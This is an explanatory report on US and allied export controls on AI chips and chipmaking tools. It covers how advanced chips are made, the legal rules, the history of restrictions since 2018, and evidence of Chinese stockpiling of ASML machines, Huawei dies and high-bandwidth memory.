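# Chip export restrictions: stockpiling, retaliation and allied agreement on chipmaking tools

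## How chip export restrictions work and who makes the tools

The United States restricts what companies may sell to China's chip industry. Its rules cover the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence and the machines that make those chips, called semiconductor manufacturing equipment or chipmaking tools. Under these export controls, a seller must get a government licence before shipping a listed item abroad or shipping to a listed buyer. The United States began applying such controls to Chinese technology firms in earnest in 2018 and has widened them several times since.

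The rules on tools probably matter more in the long run than the rules on chips, because a country that can buy the machines can eventually make its own chips. China has responded by stockpiling before new rules take effect, restricting its own exports and developing substitutes. The restrictions also depend heavily on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make some of the critical machines and most of the world's advanced chips.

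### How an advanced chip is made

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A chip factory, or "fab", builds a stack of patterned layers on the wafer by repeating the same series of steps many times.

The first step is deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. The fab then coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical and uses light to print a pattern on it, a step called lithography. In the next step, etching, ionised gas removes the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed, down to an exact depth. Other machines fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behaviour, and clean the wafer between steps. Measurement tools use electron beams and X-rays to detect errors smaller than a virus, so that the fab can correct a fault before it ruins a production run.

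Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers of every modern chip. The more precise "immersion" version passes the light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), congressional testimony by a former White House and State Department official who wants tighter controls, describes how EUV machines work. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin to plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. A series of almost perfectly smooth mirrors then carries the light to the wafer. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Tools of all kinds make up 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

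A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips on older DUV machines by printing a single layer in several passes. This technique, called multi-patterning, is slower and leaves more room for error, but it is why so much of the argument over export controls is about DUV machines.

The industry grades processor chips by "node", a figure in nanometres that roughly tracks how small the features are. At a smaller node, more transistors fit on a chip, and the same computing takes less power and space. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of the toolmakers, the most sophisticated processors are at the 3-nanometre node and hold hundreds of billions of transistors. The committee counts processors at 16/14 nanometres or below as advanced, and the US rules use the same threshold. Memory chips have separate thresholds.

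AI depends on these chips because training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model requires perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 processors. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but this takes more electricity, networking and factory capacity. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy.

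In November 2025 McGuire estimated that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and judged that China could not make processors better than 7 nanometres at scale. He expected the 20% to fall to 4% by the end of 2027. The 4% figure comes from comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's published product plans, so its accuracy depends on those plans.

### Who makes the tools and the chips

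Five companies sell 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking tools. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with revenue of $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Their product lines overlap only partly.

| Company | Country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography: about 83% of the market, and every EUV machine |
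| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Measurement and inspection |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Nikon, Canon | Japan | Lithography, mostly for older kinds of chip |

American companies are strong in tools for almost every step of chipmaking, but none sells advanced lithography machines, which come from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The US government can therefore withhold etching, deposition and measurement tools largely by regulating its own firms. To withhold lithography machines, it needs either the agreement of other governments or a legal claim over goods made on their territory.

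Japan's part in the industry goes well beyond Tokyo Electron and the two camera makers. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, among the six largest equipment companies. Japan and the United States are also the two largest suppliers of the subsystems used in other companies' tools.

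Toolmakers themselves depend on foreign suppliers. ASML buys all its critical optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. McGuire points out that the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron also contain components that only American firms make. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023, mostly outside lithography.

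The toolmakers' customers are also few. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design AI chips but outsource the manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the dominant foundry for advanced processors. China's national champion, SMIC, is much smaller and uses older processes. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron in the United States. The restrictions affect the Korean firms in two ways, because they sell a product that Washington restricts and run large memory plants in China that need restricted tools.

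### The legal instruments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for most of the American rules. It covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations and keeps a list of controlled items. Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination country, the buyer, and how the buyer will use it.

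A licence requirement is not in itself a ban. What counts is the policy BIS follows when it reviews applications. Under a policy of denial it refuses them, and under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant can show good reason otherwise, which some lawyers describe as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open. The difference can be very large. By the account in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, when both companies were already under restrictions. (These were permissions to sell, and actual shipments may have been much smaller.)

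A countrywide control applies to every buyer in China. An end-user control applies to named organisations, most of them on the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. An end-use control depends on what the goods are for, so a seller needs a licence to ship an otherwise unrestricted tool if they know it will help make advanced chips. The United States also restricts its own citizens and companies, which stopped American firms from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs, whoever had built the machines.

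Companies can escape controls on named buyers by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor after the sale, and it resumed working with American suppliers. McGuire names unlisted Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from listed ones. He would prefer countrywide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use.

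That would be much harder to evade, but it would also hit Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, since they widely use the same wafers and many of the same machines. McGuire counts this as a benefit. Such a step would also change US policy. CSIS found that the United States was selling China older equipment while withholding the newest well before 2018, and that neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration fundamentally abandoned this practice.

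Two further rules extend US export controls to foreign-made products. The de minimis rule covers a product if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule covers products made using American technology, software or equipment, even if nothing in them came from the United States.

Suppose a Japanese company builds an etching machine in Japan and sells it to an advanced fab in China. The machine's control board contains one American-made chip, worth a tiny fraction of the machine's price. An ordinary de minimis threshold would allow the sale. But in December 2024 BIS adopted a stricter test for listed types of tool, and for any tool going to certain advanced Chinese fabs, under which any American content is enough to bring the machine under US export controls. Replacing the American chip with a Taiwanese one would not help, because the rule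 also counts components made with American machines, and the Taiwanese fab will have used them. To avoid the rule, the company would need a chip from a production line that uses no American technology, which McGuire considers effectively impossible.

The United States has a legal claim over the machine but does not currently enforce it, because the December 2024 rule exempts products from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. If the Japanese company ships the machine from Japan, it must follow Japanese export law, which is less strict than American law in several respects. If it ships the same machine from a plant in a country outside the exemption, it needs a licence from Washington. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would put that exemption in doubt. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing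 chip machines in China.

### US measures since 2018

CSIS dates the current era to April 2018, when the Trump administration cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American-designed chips. Later that year, Fujian Jinhua became the first Chinese chipmaker that the United States barred from buying American tools, and it nearly went out of business. The next important step came in July 2019, when US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to send an EUV machine to SMIC, according to Reuters reporting that CSIS cites. No American rule was involved, but China has not been able to buy an EUV machine since.

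BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but foreign foundries could still make the chips that Huawei designed. BIS closed this gap in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that any company made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei later got round the rule by ordering AI chips from TSMC through third-party design firms. In December 2020 BIS also put SMIC on the Entity List, but applied strict treatment only to items needed specifically for chips at 10 nanometres and below.

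In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The rules that followed in October 2022 put countrywide controls on advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking tools, and restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs.

Nvidia's response shows why BIS has had to keep rewriting these rules. The October 2022 rules restricted its A100 and H100 processors, so it made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 600). In October 2023 BIS changed the test to total processing performance and performance density, which restricted the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20. The October 2023 rules also revised the controls on tools.

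In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, put a countrywide control on high-bandwidth memory, and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. McGuire, who worked on export control policy in government, describes the last change as a fix, because overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers had been selling to listed Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not ship to.

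The US has both tightened and loosened its export restrictions since January 2025. BIS added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March 2025 and another 23 that September. It also withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese plants, effective at the end of the year. It imposed a licence requirement on chip-design software in May 2025 but dropped it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

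The Nvidia H20 had a similar history. It became subject to a new licence requirement in the spring, and was approved in the summer on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These chips must first pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It is uncertain whether the law permits this, because the 2018 act forbids charging fees in connection with export licences.

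In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates and would have partly solved the Honor problem. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to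 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), treats as a major development.

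Most of the loosening since 2025 has concerned finished chips and design software. The main controls on tools date from 2022 to 2024.

### What the restrictions are for

The stated purposes of the restrictions have been fairly stable across administrations. The Congressional Research Service summarises them as limiting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, curbing the AI and computing that the chips support, and preserving the American lead. Officials point to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology to military use. The November 2026 rule is more specific about the dangers, citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation. Slowing China's commercial AI industry partly serves these purposes but, judging by Sullivan's speech, is also partly a goal in itself.

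Some AI governance researchers want the tool supply kept in few countries for a different reason. They want governments to be able to slow or stop dangerous AI development in any country if they decide they must. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why computing power is the usual candidate for such control. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny access to chips, and computing power, unlike data or ideas, comes in units that inspectors can count.

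Barnett's paper considers an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors would have to know where new chips were going. They might be able to do this at present, because a small number of fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those fabs depend on a handful of suppliers for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. If more countries could build chipmaking tools, there would be more fabs to watch, and some might belong to governments that refused inspection.

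This case for concentration has limits, some of which Barnett acknowledges. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so control over chips becomes less effective over time. Ansari adds that meters built into chips, which a treaty might rely on, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, and that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated that long.

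The governance argument also partly conflicts with current American policy, because an agreement of the kind Barnett describes needs China's cooperation, whereas the export controls treat China as the adversary. If the controls push China to build a complete tool industry of its own, they will help create the dispersed supply that these researchers fear. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a future ban on advanced AI development might secretly stockpile chips beforehand, and monitoring the fabs would not find those chips afterwards.

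## Stockpiling before a restriction takes effect

A Chinese chipmaker stockpiles tools when it buys more than its current production needs because it expects a future restriction. Trade data do not record the buyer's motive. A lithography machine appears in Chinese customs records and ASML's sales figures whether the buyer plans to run it next month or store it in case later purchases are blocked.

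Imports also rise for reasons other than stockpiling. An expanding fab buys machines to use as soon as they are installed, and would do so whether or not the US was planning a restriction. When a supplier clears a backlog of machines ordered a year or two earlier, deliveries jump without any new rush to buy. Every fab also keeps some safety stock, mostly spare parts, in case of breakdowns and late shipments. Companies stockpile before a restriction takes effect because buying is usually still legal then, whereas smuggling happens afterward and violates the restriction.

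Whether a purchase counts as stockpiling depends on what the buyer would have done if it had expected no restriction. Many purchases are only partly stockpiling. Suppose a company plans a factory for 2026 but buys the machines in 2023 for fear of losing access to them. The company will eventually use the machines, but buying them early is stockpiling. CSIS calls this "pulling demand forward". If it happened on a large scale, sales should later drop below their normal level, because the buyers already own what they would otherwise have ordered.

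### The buyer's decision

A chipmaker that will need a machine in a year's time can order it now or wait. Buying early ties up money, takes clean storage space and runs down the warranty, and the machine may be out of date by the time the factory is ready. Call the total cost of holding it idle C. If the chipmaker waits and a ban comes first, it loses the profit the machine would have earned, less whatever it can rescue with a domestic or second-hand tool. Call that loss L, and call the chance of a ban within the year p. Buying early pays when

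p × L > C

In a hypothetical case, holding a $60 million machine idle for a year costs a chipmaker $9 million, and going without it would cost $90 million. Buying early then saves money on average if the chance of a ban is above 10% (9 ÷ 90). A manager who puts the chance at 30% orders now, because waiting has an expected cost of $27 million and buying early has a known cost of $9 million.

The company can use the same calculation to decide how many machines to buy. It needs the first few for production it is sure of, and later ones only for lines it would build if the market boomed. If going without the tenth machine would cost only $20 million, a 30% chance of a ban makes the expected loss $6 million, and the company does not buy it. If news from Washington raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss becomes $12 million, and the company orders it. An announcement can therefore increase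 orders even when the buyer's production plans have not changed.

Chinese buyers have had good reason since 2022 to think further restrictions are likely. CSIS points out that the US government said it would update its controls every year. Subsidised finance also makes stockpiling cheaper for Chinese buyers than for most chipmakers.

L is largest where China has no good tool of its own. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) analyzes 2025 sales and finds that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in deposition, etching, cleaning and ion implantation (firing charged atoms into the silicon), but that lithography remained one of their weakest areas. The heaviest stockpiling should therefore be in lithography, and ASML's sales are the best place to look for it.

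Buyers can stockpile only as many machines as suppliers can build. ASML makes a fixed number of immersion machines a year and has other customers waiting, so a Chinese fab that needs one quickly may have to take an older model or go without. A buyer who waits can therefore lose a machine to a competitor as well as to a ban. If there is a 30% chance of a ban and an independent 20% chance of finding no delivery slot, that buyer has a 44% chance of going without (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Buyers who face both risks order early partly for fear of export controls and partly for fear of losing out to bigger customers, and nobody can tell from an order how much each fear contributed.

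### Imports and sales since 2022

Chinese import data are a better guide to stockpiling than American export data, because American toolmakers increasingly ship from other countries. CSIS compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with the exports to China recorded in US trade statistics. The two were nearly equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports because the companies had moved production to places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

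China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking machinery in 2023, according to Chinese customs data, about 14% more than in 2022, while its total imports fell. In December 2023, it imported about $1.1 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as in December 2022. From January to July 2024, it imported nearly $26 billion of chipmaking tools, more than in the same months of any earlier year.

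Of these figures, December's is the most suggestive of stockpiling, because ASML's permission to ship its better immersion machines to China expired at the end of that month. The 2024 record is harder to tie to a specific date.

ASML's quarterly results allow a closer comparison. The shares below are of machine sales, so they leave out servicing and upgrades.

| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Restrictions on tools |
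|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | The Netherlands and Japan announce controls in March |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | The Netherlands publishes its rule in June |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | Japan's rule takes effect in July, the Dutch rule in September |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | The US revises its rules; ASML makes its last deliveries under existing Dutch licences |
| January–June 2024 | 49% in both quarters | No major new rule |
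| July–September 2024 | 47% | The Netherlands extends licensing to two older immersion models in September |
| October 2024–June 2025 | 27% in all three quarters | The US widens its rules in December |
| July–September 2025 | 42% | The US issues the Affiliates Rule at the end of September |
| October–December 2025 | 36% | The US suspends the Affiliates Rule in November |

ASML's sales to China in 2023 closely fit a pattern of stockpiling. In March the Dutch government announced that ASML would need licences to export its better immersion machines. The rule took effect on 1 September, but ASML could keep delivering under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% to 46% in two quarters. Besides fear of the deadline, there was probably another cause. Memory-chip makers in other countries were cutting spending and postponing deliveries that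 year, which freed machines for Chinese customers who had been waiting.

Stockpiling explains the later sales less well. China's share of ASML's sales was highest in the first half of 2024, when ASML could no longer ship its more advanced machines there. Chinese customers were buying older models, which the Netherlands brought under its own licensing only that September, and the share dropped to 27% in the next quarter. That pattern is consistent with buyers stockpiling before the September rule. But TrendForce's *ASML Sees Sharp 2026 China Sales Drop* (2025) reports that the share rose again in the summer of 2025, to 42% from 27% a quarter earlier, when no new Dutch lithography rule was due. That was still below the 47% that ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) gives for a year before.

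China's share of sales also surged at three other large toolmakers, but it peaked at different times. In 2022 it was between a quarter and a third at Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. It reached 48% at Lam in July–September 2023, 45% at Applied Materials in the quarter to January 2024, and about 50% at Tokyo Electron in April–June 2024. By early 2025 it had fallen to 31% at Lam and 25% at Applied Materials, before rising again later in the year. The gaps between the peaks suggest that no single deadline drove the buying. Tokyo Electron's peak came almost a year after the Japanese rule took effect.

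Company accounts show that revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world at the three largest American toolmakers in every year from 2016 to 2024. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese firms were buying ahead of expected controls. This evidence of stockpiling seems weaker than the evidence from timing. The pattern began two years before the ZTE case, so something else must have driven it at first. In the same analysis, CSIS judges that China would probably have expanded its chip production massively whatever the United States did, and that many foreign companies were avoiding older kinds of chip because they feared Chinese overcapacity. Both would raise China's share of tool purchases without any stockpiling.

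### Stockpile or backlog

Toolmakers have described stockpiling by their Chinese customers. In July 2024, according to CSIS, the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, a separate Dutch company that makes deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less. The chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they had already bought. CSIS infers from this that many tools had not yet been installed. The next month, a Lam Research executive described several years of "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers.

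Executives' statements to investors that a large market has already done much of its future buying are fairly good evidence of stockpiling, since executives do not gain from saying so. The evidence is still ambiguous, because a company that has equipped three ordinary factories in two years also needs time to put that equipment to use before buying more.

ASML later gave a different explanation. On its October 2025 earnings call, chief financial officer Roger Dassen said China sales had been very high because "we have been eating into our backlog" (transcript in Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). ASML had underserved its Chinese customers when machines were scarce and was now delivering what they had ordered. *Lithography systems* (2025), an account of the results by the German technology site heise, places the underserving before 2022 and adds that the turnaround came before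 the export restrictions tightened.

A backlog can explain much of what happened in 2023 and 2024, but it explains 2025 less well. Dassen recalled that about a year before the call, China had made up around 20% of the backlog and ASML had expected its sales there to settle near that level. Instead, China accounted for about a third of machine sales in 2025, and he said the company had been "quite surprised".

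Differences in delivery times explain some of this gap. ASML's order book includes many EUV machines due for delivery more than a year ahead, which China cannot buy. On the same call, a UBS analyst assumed that DUV machines have lead times of three to six months. If so, Chinese orders would pass through the book quickly, and China's share of sales would exceed its share of the backlog even if no buyer was rushing. But ASML presumably knew this when it made its forecast, so its surprise suggests that it received many orders it had not foreseen.

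Chinese customers may still have been stockpiling despite the backlog, since buyers who fear restrictions can order early and receive their machines late if the supplier is busy. Dassen's account explains why the machines arrived when they did, but not why Chinese customers had ordered so many. Some of them placed their orders after the United States had listed Huawei and SMIC.

On balance, the timing of the late 2023 surge suggests stockpiling. Stockpiling machines and building many new factories explain the high sales of the following two years about equally well.

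### The decline that ASML forecast for 2026

If Chinese chipmakers had mostly been bringing purchases forward, their buying should eventually have slumped. In October 2025, ASML forecast something like this, telling investors that its 2026 China sales would "decline significantly" from 2024 and 2025 levels (ASML 2025). On the call, it described the expected level as more normal and predicted that its whole DUV business would shrink because of China.

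China's share did fall. In its July 2026 results interview, ASML (2026) put China at about 20% of total net sales for the year. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, says the company repeated the figure in October. But ASML's total sales had grown. By October it expected €44–45 billion for 2026 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026), so 20% comes to about €9 billion. When ASML made its forecast, it expected sales of around €32.5 billion for 2025 and promised only that 2026 would not be lower. At that level, 20% would have been €6.5 billion.

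In 2024, the best year for comparison, ASML's sales in China, including servicing, were about €10.2 billion, or 36% of its total. Those sales have since fallen by only about an eighth, although their share of the total has almost halved.

The DUV business did not shrink either. ASML now expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, and combined revenue from DUV, measurement and inspection tools to rise by about 25%. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the July interview that the company "had to reaccelerate our output" of immersion machines, which suggests it had slowed production because it expected the dip. The additional Chinese demand came mainly from companies making logic chips (processors and similar devices) for the domestic market.

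The slump expected after stockpiling has been small so far. Perhaps there was little stockpiling to work off, or perhaps the AI boom has hidden the slump, which is hard to rule out given the size of the boom. Xinhua reports that ASML expects its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and that some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. When ASML can sell everything it makes, its deliveries to China depend on how it divides its output among customers, so they are no longer a good measure of how many machines Chinese companies want.

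The boom also gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to use machines they might otherwise have left in storage, and to order more, because they are earning nearly twice as much per exported chip. According to customs data that Zhang cites, the value of China's chip exports rose by 103.9% in the first eight months of 2026, while the average value per unit rose by 95.8%, which implies that the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%.

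For tools other than lithography, the substitution of Chinese tools makes import data even harder to interpret. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, cites estimates from the Chinese research firm Jiwei that domestic tools make up about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment and 35% of the machines installed. The report attributes part of the recent shift toward domestic tools to the worldwide tool shortage. A fall in imports of etching machines could therefore mean that Chinese fabs were using up a stockpile, that they had switched to Chinese suppliers, or that foreign suppliers had none to sell. CSIS suggests that the rush for foreign tools may, in turn, have temporarily slowed the growth of demand for Chinese ones.

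A count of machines delivered but never switched on would largely settle the matter. ASML could probably make one for lithography, because it has its own installation teams.

### The notice problem

A government that bans a sale without warning leaves buyers with only what they already own. If it announces the ban months ahead, buyers learn that a ban is almost certain while they can still buy legally. Holding a machine for a few months also costs much less than holding it for years. A firm date can therefore prompt more buying than a vague, long-standing threat.

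The United States can regulate its own companies without notice, and BIS put many of its December 2024 controls into effect immediately. But the United States needs other governments' cooperation to restrict lithography machines, and negotiations take time and tend to leak. The US rules of October 2022 came more than nine months before the Japanese rule took effect and nearly eleven months before the Dutch one. Counting the deliveries that ASML made under existing licences, Chinese chipmakers had almost fifteen months to buy the better immersion machines. During that period, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from single digits to nearly half.

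Allied governments can be slow to act because they have to draft lists of controlled machines, answer to parliaments and decide what to do about signed contracts. They may also disagree with Washington, and buyers in China can take a public disagreement as a warning too. On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act, a US bill, goes "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If it passed, the bill would also give allies a deadline for matching US rules, and buyers would then have a date to stockpile by.

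ASML (2026) gives its capacity for immersion machines as around 130 in 2026. At a steady rate, that could add roughly 53 machines if the period before a restriction takes effect lasts 150 days, and 85 if it lasts 240.

China's share of immersion machines is harder to estimate. The 20% figure is too low because it is a share of all ASML's sales, including EUV. The third quarter of 2025 gives a better idea of what is possible. ASML sold €5.6 billion of machines, of which €3.4 billion were not EUV. China bought 42% of the total, about €2.35 billion, which equals 69% of non-EUV sales. China's share of immersion machines is assumed here to be 40% in ordinary times and 70% in a rush to stockpile, although the 69% also covers other kinds of machine.

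| Notice period | All immersion machines | China at 40% | China at 70% | Extra machines from the rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 53 | 21 | 37 | 16 |
| 240 days | 85 | 34 | 60 | 26 |

The rush would add 16 machines in the shorter period and 26 in the longer one, or about 12% and 20% of a year's output. If the period fell in 2027, those figures would rise to 21 and 33 machines under the same assumptions, because ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30%.

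These estimates may well be too high. If a new order takes three months to fill, machines ordered on the first day of a 150-day period arrive only in the last 60 days, and the extra deliveries come to about 6. With a six-month lead time, nothing ordered after the announcement would arrive before the deadline. ASML would also have to take machines away from customers elsewhere who are already short of them, and it may not want to upset buyers it can still serve after the deadline. But Chinese companies can order before the formal announcement. The MATCH Act has been public for months, and orders placed during the debate could be ready for delivery when the period begins.

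Governments can give less notice of a restriction if they agree among themselves first. The Netherlands announced its September 2024 rule on older immersion machines one day before it took effect, although press reports of American pressure had circulated long before. The 2019 decision on EUV was the most effective at preventing stockpiling, because it came before any machine had reached China. A government could also apply a new rule to every machine that has not shipped by the day of the announcement, even if the supplier has already signed a contract to sell it. That would remove most of the benefit of rushing, but the supplier would bear the cost, and for immersion lithography the supplier is usually ASML.

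## How long a stockpile lasts and what cannot be stored

The benefit of buying ahead depends on what a company buys. A memory stack leaves the stockpile permanently when a factory builds it into a product. A chipmaking tool can work for many years, but only with maintenance. A finished AI chip leaves storage once and then runs in a data centre for years.

### Finished chips

Huawei began stockpiling early. According to CSIS, it had bought American chips equal to "multiple years of demand" before the United States closed the gaps in its Huawei rules. Chips are well suited to stockpiling because they are small, valuable and keep well. But how many years a reserve lasts depends on sales. If a company with a two-year reserve loses half its sales, the same chips will last four years, even though the restriction has hurt it badly.

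Nvidia's Chinese customers stockpiled chips in early 2025. Asia Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others ordered $12–16 billion of H20 processors in the first quarter, and that at least a million arrived before shipments stopped. Several analysts expected this stock to run out in about a year, leaving the companies with no more chips to install, though those already running would keep working. Washington approved H20 sales again that summer, so the forecast was never properly tested.

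A ban on finished chips leaves a country with the computing power it already has but limits how much it can add. That limit still matters in AI, because competitors in other countries keep adding more.

### Dies and memory

Huawei's Ascend AI chips have relied on two stockpiled components. One is the die, the bare piece of silicon that does the computing, and the other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks. A packaging plant joins them into a finished chip. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, takes two dies and eight stacks of HBM.

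*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. CSIS separately estimates more than 2 million, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei built this reserve by evading the rules, not by buying early and legally.

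At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. According to TrendForce, industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, the dies would yield about 1.1 million working chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, but they expected production to continue because SMIC would soon be able to make enough dies itself. China had no comparable domestic source of HBM.

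Chinese companies bought most of their HBM reserve before the restriction took effect. The American plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. BIS announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if packaging ruined none of them.

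Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, has estimated how much of this was left at the start of 2026. It begins with the same 13 million stacks, so its estimate is not an independent check on the size of the original reserve. The calculation runs as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
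- Packaging ruined a fifth of what went in, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would fall from 280,000 chips to 150,000. Epoch AI supposes that Huawei put smuggled memory into some of its 2025 chips, which would have saved enough of the old stock to raise the remainder to 430,000, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

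Epoch AI's model has Huawei using up the whole reserve in 2026. Its median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old HBM reserve, including the part that smuggling saved |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM made in China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

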